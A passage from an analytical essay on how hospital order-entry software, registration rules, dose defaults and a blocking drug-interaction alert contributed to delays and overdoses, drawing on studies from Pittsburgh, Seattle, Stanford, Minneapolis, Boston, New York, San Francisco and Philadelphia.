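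The researchers then adjusted for other factors that affect a child's chance of dying and found that the odds of death after the switch were 3.28 times as high as before it (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The unadjusted figures give a ratio of about 2.4, so the measured differences between the two groups of children do not account for the rise.

The season could also have explained the increase in deaths, because the five months ran from October to March. But The Hospitalist notes that a comparison with the same five months a year earlier still linked order entry to more deaths. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries.

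None of this evidence separates the software's effects from those of everything else that changed at about the same time. Westbrook and colleagues could compare against wards still using paper, but Pittsburgh had no such wards after the sixth day. Han and colleagues wrote that their design ruled out statements about cause and effect.

### Five changes in one week

The main published objection came from medical informatics specialists. In *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) counted five changes that Pittsburgh had made together. The hospital stopped accepting orders before patients arrived and were registered, moved drug dispensing to the central pharmacy, put more distance between doctors and nurses while doctors wrote orders, changed staff roles, and introduced the software. A hospital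 could make any of the first four changes without buying a computer system. In their view, the deaths may reflect how the hospital managed the change, including its speed.

Training is another possible explanation. Digital Health reports that each staff member attended one compulsory three-hour session during the three months before the switch. Ozdas and Miller recommend training people one to four weeks beforehand, so some of the Pittsburgh staff had probably forgotten a good deal by October. A team of emergency doctors in Minneapolis later pointed out that five months is also a short time to judge a new way of working.

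Christopher Longhurst, who ran clinical computing at Stanford's children's hospital, gave another reason to suspect the transition. He said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that all of Pittsburgh's excess deaths occurred in the first three months. The article also reports that the hospital identified the causes and reversed the rise. This early rise in deaths resembles the early rise in potentially harmful errors that Westbrook and colleagues measured in Australia.

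These are good objections to the claim that order entry software kills children, but they are a much weaker defense of what Pittsburgh did, because the hospital chose all five changes and the children experienced them together. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) took roughly this view in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*, a commentary on the Pittsburgh paper. They praised the Pittsburgh doctors for publishing and warned that such problems were "not limited to their institution".

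### What Seattle and Stanford did differently

Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same vendor's system in 2003. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in the hospital's intensive care unit for 13 months before and 13 months after. Stanford's hospital, Lucile Packard, also introduced Cerner's software, in November 2007, and Longhurst and eight co-authors published its results in 2010.

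| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients compared | transferred children | children in intensive care | all admitted children |
| Number | 1,942 | 2,533, including 284 transferred | 80,063 before, 17,432 after |
| Change in death rate | 2.80% to 6.57% | 4.22% to 3.46%, not significant | about 20% lower after adjustment |

Leaders from Seattle and Pittsburgh reviewed Pittsburgh's problems together before Seattle switched. As a result, Del Beccaro and colleagues in Seattle had standard order sets and other ways to shorten ordering. The Seattle hospital also kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and it told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face instead of relying on the screen.

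Among Seattle's transferred children, the death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, but with only 284 such children, the fall could easily be due to chance. The group was still large enough to reveal a lasting effect as strong as Pittsburgh's, which would have raised the rate to about 26%. A rise that lasted only three months would be harder to detect, because only around 30 transferred children would have arrived in that time. The comparison limited to the first five months also pointed towards fewer deaths, though again not significantly.

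Stanford started its project in January 2006, a month after the Pittsburgh paper appeared, and spent nearly two years on it. Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation that the staff customized the software heavily, met monthly to share published research, and gave the hospital's board 32 indicators to watch. They included deaths because of the Pittsburgh paper. Other indicators tracked how often doctors still gave orders aloud and how long an urgent test took from the order to the result. Laboratories usually measure that time from when the sample reaches them, which hides any delay in ordering.

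Stanford improved on the ordering delay. Longhurst told Merrill, in *Study correlates CPOE with decreased mortality rates*, that urgent drugs reached patients 20% faster after the switch. Harm from drugs, already rare there, did not change significantly. He therefore suspected that speed and easier access to nurses' notes explained the fall in deaths better than the prevention of drug errors did. He also thought that waits had grown longer at Pittsburgh because its doctors could no longer place orders before a child arrived.

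His explanation is plausible, but Stanford's study, like Pittsburgh's, compared one period with another while other things were also changing. A reader who rejects Pittsburgh's result because of this design cannot accept Stanford's. *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that deaths at Stanford had already fallen after the hospital created rapid response teams in 2005. *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds*, in California Healthline, adds that the researchers thought staffing and workflow changes might have contributed to the later drop.

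Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE* describes Stanford's launch as "big-bang", meaning that the hospital switched all at once. Stanford's results therefore weaken the popular explanation that a fast switch by itself raises mortality, at least when a hospital has prepared for two years.

Seven experts comparing the Pittsburgh and Seattle papers called them "almost non-comparable" rather than contradictory. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) pointed to differences in the studies and the installations. Later results mostly resemble Seattle's. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) found no significant change in deaths in a Saudi intensive care unit.

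### The same rule in Minneapolis

An emergency department in Minneapolis is a closer test of the registration rule because it started with the same rule. In *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients in an Academic Emergency Department*, Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues studied critically ill patients of all ages at Hennepin County Medical Center. When the hospital introduced order entry in February 2007, doctors could not enter anything until the patient was in the room and a nurse or assistant had added them to the system. This delayed ordering by about three to five minutes.

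The overall death rate barely changed, from 10.32% of 2,974 patients in the year before to 10.31% of 2,969 in the year after. But the share of patients who went home from the hospital, rather than to a nursing home or other facility, fell from 66.8% to 64.3%.

Hennepin had the same rule as Pittsburgh but lacked most of the conditions that surrounded it there. It kept nearly all the drugs it needed in the room, so a late order did not delay a trip to the pharmacy. Doctors and nurses worked a few steps apart, with computers beside the bed. In the most urgent cases, such as a patient whose airway was closing from an allergic reaction, a doctor could order a life-saving drug aloud and type the order afterwards.

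Doctors still complained that someone who should have been looking at the patient was looking at a screen, and that every drug order required re-entering a username and password. The hospital did no scan or laboratory test without an electronic order, so early on doctors sometimes waited for results before discovering that nobody had ordered the test. The system also would not accept an order for a drug dosed by weight until someone had entered the patient's weight.

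The hospital later dropped the arrival rule. Staff now create an electronic record for a critical patient who is still on the way. Brunette and colleagues estimate that doctors can place about 75% of the orders before the patient arrives.

### What registration was supposed to protect

Registration gives a hospital a record to which it can attach orders, results and charges. Hospitals have good reasons to insist on it. If two babies arrive on the same night and staff know each only as "the transfer", one could get the other's drugs. Orders based on a phone call can also be out of date by the time the child arrives.

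But these purposes do not all apply at once. A nurse giving a drug has to be sure which child is in front of her. A pharmacist preparing the drug half an hour earlier needs the child's weight and a label that staff can match to the child later, and a temporary number would be enough for that label. The billing office can wait until the next day. The Pittsburgh hospital required full registration for every order before even the earliest step, whether the order was for a routine blood test or an infusion that was keeping a child alive.

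This was a specification failure by the test used for the other cases. Faster computers and better training would have shortened the typing, but a doctor would still have been unable to order for a child on the way to the hospital. It was also a wrong block. The evidence of what the hospital wanted is unusually good, because it had accepted such orders on paper until the week of the switch. The block ended once the child arrived and staff registered her, whereas some rules for AI agents block the step needed to satisfy them. Even a temporary block, though, could harm a child in shock.

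A nurse also had to activate each order, a pharmacist had to review it, and staff needed an electronic order before they could open the drug cabinet. Each requirement makes sense on an ordinary ward, where an extra ten minutes rarely matters and a second look may catch a mistake. Carcillo thought the system had been built for such wards. In intensive care, the waits added up and delayed the first dose.

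Carcillo would have liked another way to get drugs to a child who needed them fast. He expected the hospital to reply that "we shouldn't have the system at all" if doctors could go around it. That reply has some merit, because an order placed outside the system skips the allergy and dose checks, and if the exception is easy to use, busy people will use it for many orders that aren't urgent.

Other hospitals limited the exception. Hennepin allowed spoken orders only for immediately life-saving drugs and still required the doctor to enter them later, so the record was complete even though the computer's check came too late to help. At Vanderbilt, where Ozdas and Miller worked, surgeons complained that typing orders in the morning was delaying operations. The hospital applied a local rule that order entry should never interfere with good care, and it let surgeons who were short of time write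 routine, non-urgent orders on paper for ward secretaries to type in. It encouraged them to keep entering drug orders themselves, because the computer's checks were most useful for those orders.

### How much of the harm the rule can explain

The registration rule affected exactly the children whom Han and colleagues studied, and it delayed the treatments such children most need. Longhurst believed the rule probably contributed to some of the deaths. Order entry does not have to slow urgent care. Urgent drugs arrived sooner with it at Stanford, and *Computer order entry systems in the emergency department significantly reduce the time* reports the same for the sickest emergency patients in Calgary. Something about how Pittsburgh set up its system explains the different result there.

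Two points count against the rule as the main cause of Pittsburgh's excess deaths. Hennepin had the same rule and saw no rise in deaths. And if Longhurst is right that the excess deaths at Pittsburgh stopped after three months, a permanent rule doesn't explain them well, unless the hospital changed the rule or adapted to it in that time. A better explanation would be that staff were slow with unfamiliar software and then got faster. However, the Pittsburgh researchers wrote in 2005 that relations among the intensive care staff had "remained fundamentally altered", which suggests that some of the trouble lasted longer than the rise in deaths.

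The registration rule's effect probably shouldn't be judged separately, because it depended on each hospital's other procedures. At Hennepin, where drugs were in the room and orders could be given aloud, the rule caused a delay of a few minutes. In Pittsburgh, a late order also delayed the nurse's activation, the pharmacist's review and the delivery from a central pharmacy, and doctors had no faster route for a child who could not wait. An emergency route like Seattle's would have removed much of the danger even with the rule in place, so the lack of one was probably a more serious mistake than the rule.

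## Dose fields and default units in three overdose cases

The boxes in a drug order depend on one another, much as the effect of Pittsburgh's registration rule depended on the steps around it. A doctor types a number into the dose box, but the amount the patient receives is a product of several entries:

> total drug = number × body weight (if the unit is "per kilogram") × doses per day × days of treatment

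A doctor can enter the right number and still order the wrong amount. A wrong frequency can triple the total dose, and a wrong unit can multiply it by the patient's weight. Doctors often leave the frequency and unit at their defaults, so the people who set those defaults partly determine the dose.

### Potassium at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Potassium chloride treats low blood potassium, but too much of it, or a safe amount given too quickly, can stop the heart. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the site of Bates and colleagues' 1998 study, had trouble with potassium orders after it introduced order entry. In 1999 the same group published a longer study, which counted errors in one period on paper and three with order entry. The table gives rates per 1,000 patient-days. The error rates exclude missed doses, and the potassium rates are the study's counts (77 and 101 errors) divided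 by patient-days.

| | On paper | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medication errors | 142 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 26.6 |
| Dose errors | 47.5 | 34.3 | 63.9 | 21.3 |
| Dose errors with potassium | not reported | about 29 | about 57 | 0 |
| Errors that could have caused injury, caught in time | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |
| Errors that could have caused injury, not caught | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
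| All injuries from drugs | 14.7 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

In the second period with order entry, 101 of the 132 errors (77%) involved potassium. Staff seem to have caught nearly all of these, since the rate of dangerous errors caught in time rose along with the potassium errors, while the rate of uncaught ones kept falling. Staff kept patients safe by stopping bad orders that the software had let through.

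Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, blame the structure of the potassium ordering screen. They write that the hospital identified the fault and corrected it easily, but they do not describe it. Intravenous potassium is harder to fit into a form than a tablet is. A patient who needs a large amount has to receive it in portions, each given slowly enough for the heart to tolerate, so a full order gives the total, the size of each portion and the rate. A form with a single dose box lets the prescriber enter the total without specifying the portions or the rate. A pharmacist would recognize such an order as incomplete or dangerous, which would explain why staff caught so many.

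Revising the screens solved the potassium problem at the Brigham, and those errors disappeared from the count. Other dose errors rose from 13 in each of the first two periods with order entry to 40 in the third, and the published figures don't show why.

The overall error rate would have been a poor guide to the fault. Even in the second period, when the potassium screen was causing most of the errors, the total was about half what it had been on paper. By the third period it was 81% lower, which is presumably the figure Bates later cited against the Pennsylvania study. A hospital that tracked only the total would have had good reason to be pleased with its software throughout. The Brigham's researchers could see the problem because they sorted the errors by type and by drug, and counted the ones that never reached a patient.

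### A potassium overdose in New York

*Comprehensive analysis of a medication dosing error related to CPOE* (Horsky, Kuperman and Patel, 2005) reconstructs a potassium overdose at New York Presbyterian Hospital that nobody caught in time. The patient was elderly, with kidney failure and a low potassium level. According to Healthcare IT News' *IT no cure-all for prescription errors*, the patient received more than three times the maximum allowed dose by vein over about two days. Failing kidneys are poor at removing surplus potassium, so the patient had less protection from an overdose than most people.

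Horsky and colleagues described the error as a "failure in interaction among human and systems agents". They mainly blamed inadequate training, badly designed screens and a lack of warnings.

In the potassium case, staff missed a comment on the order. An invented example shows how that can cause an overdose. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to have one liter of fluid containing 40 milliequivalents of potassium (the usual American unit) at 100 milliliters an hour, which takes ten hours. On paper, she would write "one liter, then stop". The order form can stop a drip only at a set time, not after a set volume, so she types the instruction in the comment and leaves the stop time at its default of two days. A nurse who misses the comment and follows the fields hangs a new bag every ten hours. After 48 hours the patient has received 4.8 liters of fluid and 192 milliequivalents of potassium, almost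 five times what the doctor wanted.

A rule that checks the rate of this drip, or the contents of one bag, does not catch the overdose, because the rate is low and the bag is ordinary. The overdose comes entirely from how long the drip runs, which the doctor never chose.

Some forms accept a limit on either volume or time, which creates a different risk. In VistA, software developed for American veterans' hospitals, a doctor ordering a continuous drip can enter a number and then choose liters, milliliters, days or hours. WorldVistA's user guide *Ordering Continuous Infusions* explains that changing the unit erases the number, to prevent doctors from ordering a dangerous amount of fluid. Otherwise, a doctor who entered "2 liters" and then switched the unit to days would order a two-day drip, which at 100 milliliters an hour comes to 4.8 liters.

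Horsky and colleagues also found problems in the way the New York software displayed test results. The age of a potassium result matters because a blood sample taken before a drip starts can't show what the drip has done. A doctor who mistakes an old, low result for a current one may order more potassium for a patient who already has too much.

Software can reduce this risk by prompting for a new test. Kaushal and Bates describe a randomized trial in Indiana in which the computer reminded doctors about tests that should accompany their orders, such as a blood salt test when they ordered potassium. With the reminders, doctors ordered the accompanying tests and treatments more than twice as often. A new result would not have stopped the New York drip by itself, but it would have given somebody a reason to check it.

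The New York hospital, like the Brigham, had written its own software and could change it without waiting for a vendor. Jan Horsky told Healthcare IT News that the hospital had since adopted all of the paper's recommendations.

### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed more than 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic. Robert Wachter, who led UCSF's division of hospital medicine, centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the error. In a UCSF interview about the book, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said that UCSF had the best computer system money could buy, so the same error could happen anywhere.

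The boy had a rare condition that causes repeated infections, and he had come in for a colonoscopy. *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber's review of the book, traces the overdose to an attempt to correct an order. The boy's doctor had first ordered the antibiotic, Septra, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist told her to change the dose to 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total dose. The hospital had set up the software to keep whichever unit the doctor had last used, so the software recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed.

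The boy took 38½ tablets, which other accounts round to 39. His weight follows from that number:

> 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg
>
> 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The two 160s cancel out, so the number of tablets equals the boy's weight in kilograms. The same slip would have given a 12 kg toddler 12 tablets' worth of the drug, which a nurse might have found easier to believe.

The doctor's slip could only turn into an overdose because of several practices that each have a good purpose.

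| Practice | Its purpose | Its effect on this order |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing children by weight | a small child needs less of a drug than a large one | put "mg/kg" in the unit box |
| Matching the dose to a tablet | nobody can measure out 1.2 tablets accurately | made the doctor re-enter the dose |
| Keeping the last unit used | saves a step when only the number changes | turned 160 mg into 160 mg/kg |
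| Dispensing by robot | packs exactly what the order calls for | removed a pharmacist who might have noticed the quantity |
| Scanning a barcode at the bedside | catches a tablet or dose that does not match the order | confirmed that 39 tablets matched the order |

The first two practices often conflict. A dose calculated from a child's weight seldom comes to a whole number of tablets. At 5 mg/kg, for example, this boy's dose would have been 192.5 mg, or 1.2 tablets. Someone then has to change the dose to match a tablet, and a doctor who does this is thinking in milligrams while the dose field is still set to milligrams per kilogram. The hospital had therefore created a risk of overdose in a correction that doctors make routinely.

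Keeping the old unit makes sense when a doctor changes 5 mg/kg to 4 mg/kg, but not when she replaces a weight-based dose with a fixed one. The software treated both as a change of number, much as the Pennsylvania system treated a replacement order as an additional one. It could have distinguished them only by how absurdly high 160 mg/kg is. The Hospitalist reports that the software did flag the dose at each stage, and that people left it unchanged every time.

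The same article attributes the overdose to one wrong number in one field. In Salber's account, the doctor typed the number she intended, 160, but the unit was wrong. Carefully rereading the number would therefore not prevent a repeat.

The nurse who received the tablets was working on an unfamiliar ward and had been at the hospital for ten months. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her, but she decided against asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the first tablet, the computer showed that the intended dose was indeed 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. Salber adds that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. He took them all, had a major seizure, and eventually recovered.

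The scan seems to have settled the nurse's doubts, but it gave her no new information about whether the dose was right. A barcode check compares the tablets with the order, so it would have produced the same result whether the doctor had meant 39 tablets or one. The hospital wanted to know that the boy was about to get the right treatment, but the software checked only that he was about to get the treatment in the order. This is the clearest specification failure in the story, because better equipment and training would not change what the scan compares.

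Salber concludes that the staff apparently relied on the computer more than on their common sense. That fairly describes the last steps, when people had 39 tablets in front of them, but it is a weaker explanation of the first step, when a doctor typed the number a pharmacist had asked for. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports Wachter's view that staff were under pressure to keep up and that some feared looking incompetent if they questioned an order. Both the pressure and the fear would make a nurse more willing to accept a reassuring screen.

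Wachter opposed a return to paper orders. He told UCSF that patients are "far safer with computers than without them", and he warned against romanticizing the days of illegible prescriptions. Still, a paper order might well have prevented this overdose. A doctor correcting it by hand would have written "160 mg" in full, because there would have been no old unit to leave in place.

### A default of three times a day

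UCSF's default changed with the previous order, but a hospital can also choose a fixed default that is wrong for some patients. *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) discusses a 33-year-old man whose doctors planned to send him home on 500 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, once a day. The software's default for phenytoin was three times a day. The resident who wrote the prescription was fairly new to the software and did not notice, and an outside pharmacy filled the prescription as written. The man took 1,500 mg a day for two days, until his mother saw that he was having trouble walking and called his doctors. He had no lasting harm.

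The resident clearly knew the right frequency, because he wrote "once daily" in his discharge note, where he had to enter it himself. The error was in a field that the software had filled in for him.

The hospital then changed the default to once a day. This would have prevented the man's overdose, but the right frequency for phenytoin still depends on the size of each dose. A doctor who entered 500 mg and overlooked the old default ordered three times too much. Doctors also commonly prescribe 100 mg three times a day, and one who enters 100 mg but overlooks the new default orders only a third of the intended amount, which may lead to a seizure in a patient with epilepsy.

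A designer can avoid both errors by offering whole orders, such as "100 mg three times a day" and "300 mg once a day", so that the doctor chooses the dose and frequency together. Baysari also recommends ready-made orders, but as a way to guide doctors without showing them too many alerts. These orders work well for common regimens. A doctor who wants something unusual still has to fill in the boxes one at a time, with defaults that suit unusual orders least.

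Doctors can learn a fixed default, which is one advantage it has over the kind UCSF used. A doctor who often orders phenytoin will get used to changing the box from its starting value of three times a day. She can't learn the starting unit for Septra this way, because typing 160 produces one tablet or dozens depending on what somebody entered earlier.

### Whether to fill the box in advance

Baysari doubts that default times are worth having. She and her colleagues studied two commercial prescribing systems and found that doctors sometimes failed to change a default time that was wrong for the patient. This happened 17 times per 100 admissions with one system and 3 times per 100 with the other. She argues that a default gives the doctor the extra task of considering whether it fits. The gap between the two systems suggests that the error rate depends a good deal on how a hospital sets its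 defaults, though differences between the patients or the staff could also have contributed.

Nurses benefit from default times even when doctors do not. In an example from AHRQ PSNet, the software schedules a twice-daily drug for 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., so nurses do not have to remember a different schedule for each patient. If the box were empty, each doctor would choose a time, and a nurse with several patients could end up giving drugs throughout the shift, extra work that the doctors would not see.

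But the same source describes a case where a default time was dangerous. At 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, doctors ordered an antibiotic every six hours for a 75-year-old man with a blocked and infected bile duct. The software scheduled the first dose for the "next logical" time, four hours later. The pharmacist realized that this patient could not wait and tried to override the default, but the software then changed the start date from Tuesday to Wednesday, extending the delay from four hours to 25. On Wednesday morning, the doctor discovered that the man had not received any antibiotic.

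Paying attention to the default did not prevent this error. The pharmacist noticed the default, understood why it was wrong and corrected it, but a second field then changed without his intending it. AHRQ PSNet suggests that rechecking the order, or an alert about the 25-hour delay, might have prevented the error. Showing the first dose as "in 25 hours" next to the date would have given the same warning without interrupting anyone.

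The best argument for defaults is that hurried doctors also leave good ones in place. Kaushal and Bates count default doses, routes and frequencies as basic decision support. They describe a Brigham study in which a broad range of such tools led to five improvements in the types, doses and frequencies of drugs prescribed. They also cite a review of 15 articles on computerized dosing advice, which found 6% fewer adverse drug reactions. Neither result isolates the effect of defaults. Most of the research they reviewed came from three institutions with their own sophisticated systems, where staff could quickly correct a bad default. Kaushal and Bates also warned that an incorrect default dose could lead doctors to order the wrong amount.

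The choice between a default and an empty box comes down to a comparison of two error rates:

> errors with a default = share of orders it does not suit × share of those that the doctor fails to correct
>
> errors with an empty box = share of orders for which the doctor picks a wrong value

Suppose that when a box starts empty, doctors pick the wrong value from the menu 2% of the time, and that when it has a default, they overlook one in five unsuitable ones. A default that suits 95% of orders then produces errors in 1% of them (5% × 20%), half the rate for the empty box. A default that suits only 80% of orders produces errors in 4%, twice the rate for the empty box. These numbers are invented, but a hospital could measure its own. It could start with how often doctors change each default, because a default that they change a third of the time probably causes harm in some of the orders where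 they leave it unchanged.

The comparison should also account for the severity of each error. A doctor who overlooks a default start time usually delays a routine drug by a few hours, but overlooking a default unit can make the dose wrong by a factor of ten or forty. A default unit might therefore cause fewer errors than an empty box and still be more dangerous. Errors caused by defaults also mainly affect unusual patients, such as a boy the size of a much younger child or a man who needs his antibiotic tonight, and these patients may be the least able to withstand a mistake.

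Doctors are more likely to think about a forced choice if the software leaves only a few fields empty, the ones where a mistake would be serious. A doctor admitting a patient might write 12 drug orders. If the unit, route, frequency and start time all started empty, she would have 48 choices to make, nearly all of them obvious, and people who face that many obvious choices stop thinking about them. The doctors Koppel described, who made up entries to get past mandatory fields, were responding to the same kind of demand.

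It makes sense to require doctors to choose the unit, partly because a designer can limit the extra work to moments when a mistake is likely. The rule in VistA erases the number when a doctor changes the unit. UCSF needed roughly the reverse, a rule that clears the unit when a doctor replaces the number in a weight-based order. The doctor would then have had to choose between "mg" and "mg/kg" just after typing 160, while she still remembered the pharmacist's request for 160 mg. New orders would take no longer. Doctors who were only adjusting a weight-based dose would have to choose the same unit again, but that is little extra work.

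Some hospitals can remove the choice of unit altogether. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* cites a joint policy of three American medical and nursing organizations that emergency departments should weigh children on scales that show only kilograms. If a scale can also show pounds, someone may read 44 pounds and enter 44 in a box meant for kilograms. The child weighs 20 kg, so every weight-based dose will be 2.2 times what it should be. A kilogram-only scale prevents this error without giving staff another decision to make. Removing the choice would not have worked for the dose box at UCSF, because doctors there had good reasons to use both milligrams and milligrams per kilogram.

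A hospital also has to discover which of its defaults are dangerous. The Brigham found its potassium problem by counting errors that staff had caught, whereas New York, UCSF and the hospital in the phenytoin case changed or examined their systems after a patient had received an overdose. Wachter told UCSF about a visit to Boeing, where pilots spent thousands of hours testing a new cockpit while the engineers who designed it watched from behind them. Doctors often have to round a child's dose to a tablet, so engineers who watched them revise orders for a few days might well have seen someone type a fixed dose into a box still set to milligrams per kilogram.

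## A blocking alert tested in a randomized trial

At UCSF, the software flagged the overdose of Septra at every stage, but each time staff could carry on with the order. In 2006 Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began testing a block on the same antibiotic, to prevent a dangerous drug combination rather than an overdose. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) published the results as *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the block, so they could compare the two groups over the same months.

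The trial took place at two Philadelphia hospitals, one of which Koppel had studied. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that Strom deliberately tested a commercial order-entry product, unlike most earlier researchers on decision support.

### Why the combination is dangerous and sometimes necessary

Warfarin slows clotting by interfering with how the body uses vitamin K. Doctors give it to people at risk of dangerous clots, such as those with an artificial heart valve. Because too little lets clots form and too much causes bleeding, patients need regular blood tests. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Septra or Bactrim, can make a safe dose of warfarin act like a larger one. In *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023) explain that the antibiotic inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and probably also disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin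 K.

They cite a study of warfarin patients aged 65 or older in which those who took the antibiotic had 2.7 times the odds of going to the hospital with bleeding. The danger takes days to build up. In another study they cite, the odds of a hospital stay for gut bleeding were about 1.5 times as high in the first five days after the antibiotic, and 2.5 times as high on days six to ten.

Some patients still need both drugs. The antibiotic is a standard way to prevent and treat Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Withholding either drug could put someone with HIV and an artificial heart valve in serious danger. A doctor can prescribe both, lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood more often. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said in its statement on the trial that about 300 patients a year received both drugs and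 that this was sometimes warranted.

### The block and its two exits

The alert blocked a resident or nurse practitioner from ordering one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, or from ordering both at once. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because a clinician could still get the order through by a deliberately inconvenient method.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the alert's wording, which described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa" (the antibiotic). A doctor adding the antibiotic for an urgent need had to phone the hospital pharmacy. Doctors could also get past the alert without calling by entering prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic.

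The alert's wording left a gap for patients who were already taking the antibiotic for a serious infection and then needed warfarin as well. Its first sentence allowed the combination because the need for the antibiotic was urgent. But the next sentence told doctors ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic, and directed only doctors ordering the antibiotic to the pharmacy. The alert also didn't mention the Pneumocystis exit, so doctors had to notice it some other way.

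In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn about bleeding. This was already the hospital's policy, but some clinicians had kept prescribing the two drugs together.

### What the alert changed

The analysis covered 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them residents. Only about 5% of them ever ordered the combination during the trial.

| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's call |
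|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the group | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who ordered the combination | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have set one off | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Adjusted for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds ratio for reordering was 0.12. Strom and Schinnar describe this as an 88% lower likelihood, which overstates the effect. The odds fell by 88%, but the share of orders that clinicians placed again fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

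The alert worked best in the first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end of the trial. Clinicians may have learned how to get past the alert, or grown used to the message. Citing Pneumocystis was the easy way past the alert, but they gave that reason only seven times, so abuse of it doesn't explain the decline.

Each month the investigators also looked for patients whom the alert had kept from getting a drug they needed, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it as a preventive treatment never got it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

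The university's ethics review board nevertheless considered the delays serious enough to end the trial on February 13, 2007, about a month early, and the hospitals went back to the pharmacists' calls. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would help that it questioned whether the control group could ethically go without it. It approved the trial only with the monthly checks that later uncovered the four delays.

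Strom told Reuters Health, in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, that the delays probably happened because clinicians were interrupted while prescribing and never made the call. When a system refuses an order and leaves the doctor to restart it, a brief distraction can leave the patient untreated, much as the automatic cancellations after surgery did in Koppel's study. This can happen even when the designers have planned for an exception. If the patient who missed the preventive antibiotic needed it for Pneumocystis, the usual reason for giving this drug preventively, the system already had an exception for that use, and the patient still went without the drug.

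### Ten minutes and two kinds of error

The main result is based on what clinicians did in the ten minutes after an alert. It measures compliance, and it can count bad care as a success or good care as a failure. A doctor who saw the alert, forgot to phone and left a patient without a necessary antibiotic for three days was counted as having given the desired response, because the doctor hadn't reordered the drug within ten minutes. A doctor who followed the instructions by stopping the antibiotic and then ordering warfarin again would count as a failure by the stated definition, because warfarin was the drug that set off the alert. Of the 83 reorders in the alert group, 78 were for warfarin, and some of these may have come from doctors who followed the instructions.

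The ten-minute limit also favors an alert over a phone call. A pharmacist who reached the doctor after half an hour could still get the order canceled well before the patient was at much risk of bleeding, but the cancellation would come too late to count as a success.

Nobody compared how many patients bled in each group, so the trial does not show whether the alert did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge this and add that someone would have to review the records of the patients who took both drugs. Even that review might not have answered the question. If 5% of patients had a serious bleed, groups of 52 and 44 would have two or three each, too few to detect a real difference between the groups.

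David Bates, who led the Brigham studies, wrote in an editorial that the antibiotic is the single best drug for some serious infections, according to International Business Times. He argued that patients with those infections risked more from a delay in treatment than from the interaction the alert was meant to prevent. His argument is persuasive for those patients, but it does not cover every patient whose order triggered the alert. The board also had a difficult decision, because it could read the charts of four patients who had missed their drugs but could not identify the patients who had avoided a bleed because of the alert.

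Whether the block prevents more harm than it causes depends on how often patients really need both drugs. Suppose 1,000 orders set off a block. When the patient does not need both drugs, assume the block prevents half of the combinations and each prevented combination would have had a 2% chance of causing a serious bleed. When the patient does need both, assume the exit fails one time in five and each failure has a 10% chance of causing serious harm.

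> bleeds prevented = orders without a real need × 50% × 2%
>
> patients harmed by delay = orders with a real need × 20% × 10%

| Orders with a real need for both drugs | Bleeds prevented | Patients harmed by delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 7 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |

On these invented figures, the block does more good than harm if fewer than a third of the orders reflect a real need. If a better exit from the block failed only one time in 20, that limit would rise to two thirds. The Philadelphia trial showed roughly how much the block changed ordering, but it did not measure how many orders reflected a real need, or either kind of harm.

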